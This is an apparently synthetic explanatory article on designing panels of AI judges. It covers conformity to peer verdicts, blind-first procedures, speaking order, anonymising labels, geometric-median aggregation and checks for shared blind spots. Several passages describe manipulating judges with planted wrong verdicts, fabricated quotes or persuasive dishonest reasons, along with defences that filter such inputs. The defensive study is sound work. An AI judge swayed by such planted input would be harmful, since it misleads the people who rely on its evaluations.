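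These results support hiding peers' names, titles, model families and credentials from a judge, because the labels change verdicts whether or not the peer is right. Anonymity makes it harder for a judge to give more accurate peers the extra weight they deserve, but the designer can recover most of that benefit by measuring each judge's accuracy and weighting the votes afterwards, without telling the judges. The majority would still influence anonymous judging, and that influence accounted for the original 13.3%. Labelling all peers as outsiders would reduce it further, but would probably make the judge ignore good advice too.

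### Does the gap between weak and strong judges close?

In the experiment by Soffer and colleagues, reasoning cut conformity from 27.8% to 14.3% for the two smallest models and from 7.1% to 2.6% for the four largest. The gap between the groups shrank from about 21 percentage points to 12, but the small models went from conforming about four times as often as the large ones to more than five times as often. Since all the peers were wrong, part of the improvement in both groups may come from a greater tendency to ignore peers, whether or not they are right.

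Prompts that ask for firmness help a weak judge even less, because they make it keep more of its own answers, which are wrong more often than a strong judge's. The same prompts might help a strong judge with weak peers.

Of these measures, only training has let a small model overtake a larger one. When shown a false majority, the trained Qwen3-4B was right 83.3% of the time, compared with 75.2% for an untrained 14-billion-parameter model from the same family. The larger model might have regained its lead if Wang and colleagues had trained it too. Training doesn't make every weak model steady, though. Llama-3.2-3B still chose the false majority's answer more than 60% of the time after the same training.

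## When should judges see each other's verdicts?

Judges should usually record a verdict before they see anyone else's, and on many panels they don't need to see the other verdicts. A designer who has every judge's blind verdict and knows roughly how accurate each judge is can combine the verdicts with a formula. Showing judges each other's verdicts is worth the risk mainly when they can also share reasons or evidence, which no formula can recover from a yes or no.

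### A panel of three

Suppose three judges answer yes-or-no questions and make independent errors. One is right 85% of the time, and the other two are each right 65% of the time.

| Arrangement | Panel is right | Panel is unanimous | Unanimous verdict is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, simple majority | 81% | 38% | 95% |
| Blind, weighted by log-odds | 85% | 38% | 95% |
| Both weak judges copy the strong one | 85% | 100% | 85% |
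| One weak judge copies the other, simple majority | 65% | 61% | 91% |

Under the log-odds rule, the strong judge has a weight of 1.73 and each weak judge has 0.62, so the two weak judges together can't outvote the strong one. The panel would be just as accurate if both weak judges copied the strong one, but it would be less useful. When blind judges all agree, they are right 95% of the time, which is a good reason to skip further checks. When the weak judges copy, the panel always agrees, so its agreement adds no information.

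Blind verdicts also help identify the items where expert review would be most useful. The strong judge disagrees with both weak judges on 17% of items and is right on only 62% of those. An expert who never errs could raise the panel's accuracy from 85% to 91% by reviewing just these items. If copying had hidden the disagreements, the expert would have to pick the same number of items at random, and accuracy would reach only about 88%.

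The worst arrangement is for one weak judge to copy the other. The two then outvote the strong judge whenever they disagree with it, so the panel is only as good as one weak judge. Giving the strong judge's vote more weight than both weak votes combined would avoid this, but the designer has to know which judge is strong.

Real judges share errors, so 95% is optimistic for a unanimous blind panel. For Kohli's nine judges, the figure was 91%.

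### Blind first, then reveal

Guerra and colleagues suggest that AI judges could rate an answer blind, then report whether seeing their peers' discussion changes the rating. The system should store both verdicts and exactly what the judge saw in between, so that anyone can audit any change later.

Asking for two verdicts roughly doubles the cost. It can also make the second verdict worse, because people and models both tend to stick to an answer they have already given. With AI judges, unlike people, the designer can avoid this by showing the model the other judges' verdicts in a new conversation that doesn't include its first answer.

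A panel can also show judges each other's verdicts but count only their original ones, as in the grant-review experiment. This prevents judges from swaying each other's counted verdicts, but it also discards any corrections they make.

Outsiders may doubt that the first verdicts were blind. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes a "commit-reveal" protocol for a related problem, in which judges favour or penalise an answer because they know which model wrote it. Each judge records a locked score on a shared ledger before anyone discloses the models' identities, so no one can alter the score afterwards. The same procedure would work for peer verdicts. Within one organisation, an ordinary log with timestamps is probably enough.

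The best-known blind-first procedure for people is the Delphi method, which the research institute RAND developed in the 1950s. Experts read the same briefing and independently write down their estimates and reasons. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of where they agree and disagree, including the reasons for unusual estimates. The experts revise their estimates, and the process repeats until the estimates settle.

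A three-round Delphi study with people typically takes three to four months, according to Lorenz and Fritz (2026) in *Scalable Delphi*. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) reports that some studies lost more than 90% of their participants, and that the facilitator's framing affects what the panel learns about its own views. Replacing people with models solves the problems of delay and dropout, but not the problem of framing.

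Lorenz and Fritz ran Delphi with panels of five AI experts, each with a different persona, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. On questions about ransomware, personas running on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 after feedback. The same persona running on different models differed by 4.8 points in the first round and 4.4 after feedback. The differences between models were therefore almost nine times as large as the final spread within a panel. Lorenz and Fritz recommend measuring uncertainty from the first round and from the differences between models, instead of from the final spread.

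The human experts in the original ransomware study also moved towards their panel's average. It is less clear whether the feedback round makes estimates more accurate. The AI panels' predictions correlated closely with known success rates on cybersecurity tests (0.91 to 0.98 for the two strongest models), but in those tests each AI expert answered only once and saw no feedback.

### Who speaks first

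In some panels, judges speak in turn and read everything said before them, so only the first opinion is blind. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) tested the effect of speaking order in *When Order Matters*. They formed groups from two copies of a weak model and one stronger model, using ten pairings. Each group discussed about 800 multiple-choice questions for four rounds and then voted. The groups did this once with the strong model speaking first and once with it speaking last.

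| | Accuracy | Share of disagreements the strong model won |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model alone | 41.3% | |
| Strong model alone | 62.3% | |
| Group, strong model last | 66.4% | 58.8% |
| Group, strong model first | 68.8% | 79.8% |

The last column covers questions on which the two models gave different answers alone and the group chose one of those answers. The group chose the weak model's answer far more often when the strong model spoke last, although the increase was smaller when the strong model was much more capable.

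Giving the strong model more influence did not always help. When it spoke last, a prompt that made it less agreeable raised its share of wins to 68.4% and the group's accuracy to 68.1%. Also making the weak models more agreeable raised the strong model's share to 71.4% but lowered accuracy to 67.2%. The weak models were apparently right often enough for their input to be useful. The groups also did better than the strong model alone, but this is weaker evidence because the strong model answered only once when alone and four times in a group.

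*Beyond Inefficiency* (2026) also found the model that opened a debate won more often than chance. But order made little difference among the ICML reviewers, perhaps because they had already written full reviews.

If judges must give their verdicts in turn, the most accurate one should therefore go first, although the others then become a poorer check on its mistakes. Collecting blind verdicts removes most of the problem, but the order in which a judge reads them can still matter. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which models wrote their views independently and the views placed later in the prompt had more influence. Designers should shuffle the order for each judge.

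### Showing reasons and evidence

A reason can help a judge more than a verdict can, if the judge can check it. *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (Alqithami, 2026) proposes a way to require checkable evidence. Under rules fixed in advance, an agent can change its answer only if software can validate a piece of supporting evidence, such as a retrieved passage or a program's output. The system logs the evidence with each change, so an auditor can later see what justified it.

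When peers offer only opinions, these rules preserve every original answer, including the wrong ones. Alqithami also tested the rules on 200 scientific claims for which the agents could retrieve evidence. Accuracy was 53.0% with the rules and 49.0% without them. The rules improved 20 answers and worsened 12, but a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about a fifth of the time. Giving a model the retrieved passages without any discussion was more accurate than either, at 61.5%.

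Shu found something similar with judges of image descriptions. A reference sentence from a strong model outside the panel raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. This gain was clearly larger than chance would explain, unlike the gain from quoting the judges' peers.

Extracted evidence should supplement the original answers rather than replace them. *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (2026) tested a judge that extracted evidence from a pair of answers, then chose between them in a second call that contained only the extracts. This made its evaluations worse. A judge that sees only another judge's extracts can't notice what was left out.

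Reasons can also mislead a judge, because a skilled liar can write persuasive ones. The safest reasons point to something the judge can check quickly, such as a line of code, a quotation or a failing test case.

### Hiding names and vote counts

When models discuss a question, each usually sees its own previous answer labelled as its own and the others' answers labelled as other agents'. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, removed these labels and shuffled the answers. They tested five open models on four sets of questions, in groups of copies of the same model.

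With labels, Qwen2.5-32B switched to a disagreeing peer's answer 80% of the time on medical questions and kept its own 19% of the time. Without them, the figures were 51% and 49%, about what one would expect of a model choosing between two answers by equally capable authors. Labels made models more likely to choose the peer's answer in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. They affected Qwen2.5-32B less than the 7-billion-parameter version on three question sets, but more on the medical one.

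Hiding the labels also made the 32-billion-parameter model more selective about changing its answers on the medical questions. It switched from a right answer to a peer's wrong one 64% less often, but corrected its own mistakes only 15% less often. Most prompts produce a worse trade-off between the two.

Shu, however, found that relabelling a judge's own observation as a peer's made no difference. Shu's judges read a single quote about a picture, whereas the models Choi and colleagues tested had to choose between two complete answers. Labels may matter more when a model has to decide whose answer to keep.

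Anonymity may also stop a judge from recognising an expert. When Choi and colleagues gave copies of Qwen2.5-7B different personas, hiding the labels reduced how often they followed a "doctor" on medical questions from 52% to 35%. But with the labels shown, they followed a generic "assistant" even more often, 64% of the time, so the labels had not led them to favour the doctor. Hiding the labels cut that rate by a third too, to 43%. The doctor persona was also the same model with a different prompt, so it may not have deserved more trust.

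Vote counts are harder to hide, because a summary of arguments usually reveals which side has more support. One solution is to weaken the effect of repetition by showing each distinct argument once, however many judges made it. If the votes are independent, hiding the count withholds good evidence from the judge, but the designer can still use the count when combining the verdicts.

### Combining the verdicts

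To weight judges by accuracy, the designer has to test them before they see each other's verdicts. Suppose the two weak judges in the panel of three copied the strong one during the test. All three would score 85%, and the log-odds formula would count their agreement as three independent opinions. It would then give more than 99% confidence to verdicts that are right 85% of the time.

Accuracy weights also don't protect a panel from a judge that is usually good but occasionally fails badly. A model may return a badly formatted reply that the software reads as a score of zero, for example. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, tested a method for panels that score answers on several qualities at once, such as helpfulness and correctness. Each judge's scores form a point $y_i$ in space. Instead of averaging the points, the method finds the geometric median, the point with the smallest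 total distance to all of them:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_{y} \sum_i \lVert y - y_i \rVert$$

When three judges each give a single score, the geometric median is the middle score. If they give 4, 4 and 0, the average is 2.7 and the median is 4. One bad score can pull the average any distance if scores have no limit, but the geometric median stays within bounds as long as fewer than half the scores are bad.

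Acharya and colleagues used 13 open judges with 4 to 675 billion parameters and deliberately corrupted some of their scores. In one test, they replaced 30% of each judge's sets of scores with random extremes. A panel of three small judges, with 38 billion parameters in total, then had a typical error of 1.18 points when its scores were combined by geometric median and about 1.45 when they were averaged. The largest single judge had an error of 1.55, but its scores were corrupted in the same way and had no other judges' scores to offset them. When the bad scores were all zeros, the geometric median's advantage over the average was much smaller.

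When no scores were corrupted, the geometric median increased error by at most 6.4% and usually by less than 1%. That small increase is worth accepting for protection against corrupted scores, especially in panels of weak judges. Real formatting failures affected 0.6% of scores on one dataset but reached 33% for the smallest judge on multilingual prompts.

The method can't correct a mistake that most of the judges share, and the three-judge panels were worth only about 1.5 independent votes. Its guarantees also don't cover judges who see each other's scores. Those judges could copy one bad score until it was no longer in the minority, and the median would then be bad too.

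### Checking quotes and agreement

Blind verdicts can also help a panel decide which peer statements are safe to show. Shu's defence uses the judges' blind answers about the disputed detail of an image. Before showing a judge a peer's quote, the system compares the quote with the position that most of the other judges' answers support. If the two conflict, the system discards the quote and keeps the judge's blind verdict.

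The check blocked 84.9% of fabricated wrong quotes on the larger dataset and reduced the judges' loss of accuracy from these quotes from 20.3 percentage points to 0.5. The loss shrank by more than the share of quotes blocked, probably because the panel already believed the quotes that passed, so there were fewer correct verdicts to overturn.

The check also discarded 4.9% of the correct statements that real peers had made. These may have been among the most valuable, since they include cases where one judge noticed something that most others missed. The defence also works only if most judges are honest and don't make the same mistake. It would fail if an attacker could forge most of the blind answers, or if an image misled most of the panel.

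Shared blind spots need a check from outside the panel. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, describe a way to decide when one is necessary. Three small models judged whether factual claims were true without looking anything up. The researchers first gave them false claims and measured how often they accepted the same ones. The main measure, which Zhou and Lin call false-consensus lift, is

$$L = \frac{q}{p_1 p_2 p_3}$$

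where $q$ is the share of false claims that all three judges accept and $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the shares that each accepts. If each judge accepts 30% of false claims, independent judges would all accept the same one 2.7% of the time. If they actually do so 8.1% of the time, the lift is 3.

The method treats a panel as risky if the lift exceeds 1.5, the average correlation between the judges' false acceptances exceeds 0.15, and the excess agreement is statistically significant. From then on, whenever a majority of the panel accepts a claim, the same judges must check it against a trusted reference, while rejected claims stay rejected.

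| False claims with altered numbers | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Checks with a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no references | 42.7% | 58.1% | 0 |
| Check only when judges disagree | 20.1% | 76.2% | 420 |
| JuryProbe | 0% | 58.1% | 454 |
| Check every claim | 0% | 100% | 900 |

For claims with altered names, JuryProbe reduced false acceptances from 11.9% to zero. Checking only the claims the judges disagreed on missed every false claim they had all accepted. JuryProbe caught these for about half the cost of checking everything, but it never reviews rejections, so more than 40% of the true claims with altered-number counterparts stayed rejected.

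These figures apply when the references are excellent. With a crude search tool for scientific claims, false acceptances still fell from 21.1% to about 2%, but the share of true claims accepted fell from 59.5% to around 30%. Stronger judges also needed the checks, since a panel of models with 27 to 72 billion parameters unanimously accepted 21 of 190 false scientific claims.

Once JuryProbe flags a panel as risky, it checks every accepted claim. Its only advantage over always doing so is that it can identify panels that don't need the checks. It did this consistently on a set of claims built to contain obvious contradictions, but Zhou and Lin found no natural set on which it could. A team that can obtain references should probably check every accepted claim.

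### When exposure is worth its risk

Showing a judge its peers' verdicts is easiest to justify when that judge must make the final decision and the peers are more accurate, independent of each other, and able to give reasons the judge can check. A junior doctor deciding alone whether to discharge a patient could gain a lot from two specialists who examined the patient separately and can point to evidence on the scan. If one specialist just read the other's notes, the doctor has only one independent opinion.

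A panel that combines verdicts with a formula has less to gain from showing judges each other's verdicts. In the three-judge example, showing the strong judge's verdict to the weak judges could raise their accuracy from 65% to 85%, but the weighted panel would be no more accurate than before. Exposure improves the panel only if it helps on items that the formula gets wrong.

The panel could therefore limit discussion to the 17% of items on which no other judge agrees with the strong one. The strong judge is already right on 62% of these items, so discussion helps only if it gets more of them right. If it got 80% right, overall accuracy would rise from 85% to 88%, and the agreement on the other items would still come from judges who hadn't seen each other's verdicts.

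Judges should not see each other's verdicts when someone has a motive to manipulate them, when others will treat the verdicts as independent evidence, or when the verdicts will train another model. In particular, a weak judge should not see another weak judge's verdict without the reasoning behind it, since it cannot check that verdict and would gain little by following it.

### A short test

A team can find out how its own judges behave by testing them on about 300 items with known correct verdicts, drawn from its real work and including hard cases.

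1. **Check the judges blind.** A judge that can't separate good answers from bad ones isn't worth testing further.
2. **Run each item four times per judge, in fresh conversations.** Two runs include neutral text about as long as the peer verdicts would be. One includes the peers' real blind verdicts, with reasons if the finished system would show them. One includes planted wrong verdicts in the same format. For three judges, this takes 3,600 judgments.
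3. **Count harmful and beneficial revisions for each judge.** The two neutral runs show how many verdicts change anyway. Averaging across judges would hide opposite reactions, such as those that Guerra and colleagues found.
4. **Test whether the gains exceed chance.** McNemar's test, which Yang and colleagues use to compare judges on the same examples, ignores items where the judge was right both times or wrong both times. If real peer verdicts caused 30 beneficial revisions and 14 harmful ones, a gap that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.
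5. **Compare whole panels.** The team should set the accuracy weights on half the items, then compare the exposed panel with the blind weighted vote on the other half. It should also compare how often each panel's unanimous verdicts are right.

The planted verdicts show how much damage one faulty or dishonest peer could do. If the exposed panel doesn't clearly beat the blind weighted vote, the team has no reason to accept that risk.

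After launch, the system can hide peer verdicts on a random 5% of items and keep measuring the difference. The team should also repeat the full test when it changes a model or starts judging a new kind of material. For example, Zhou and Lin's method had found a panel safe on one set of claims, but when they replaced the false claims with ones containing altered numbers, the panel accepted 42.9% of the replacements.
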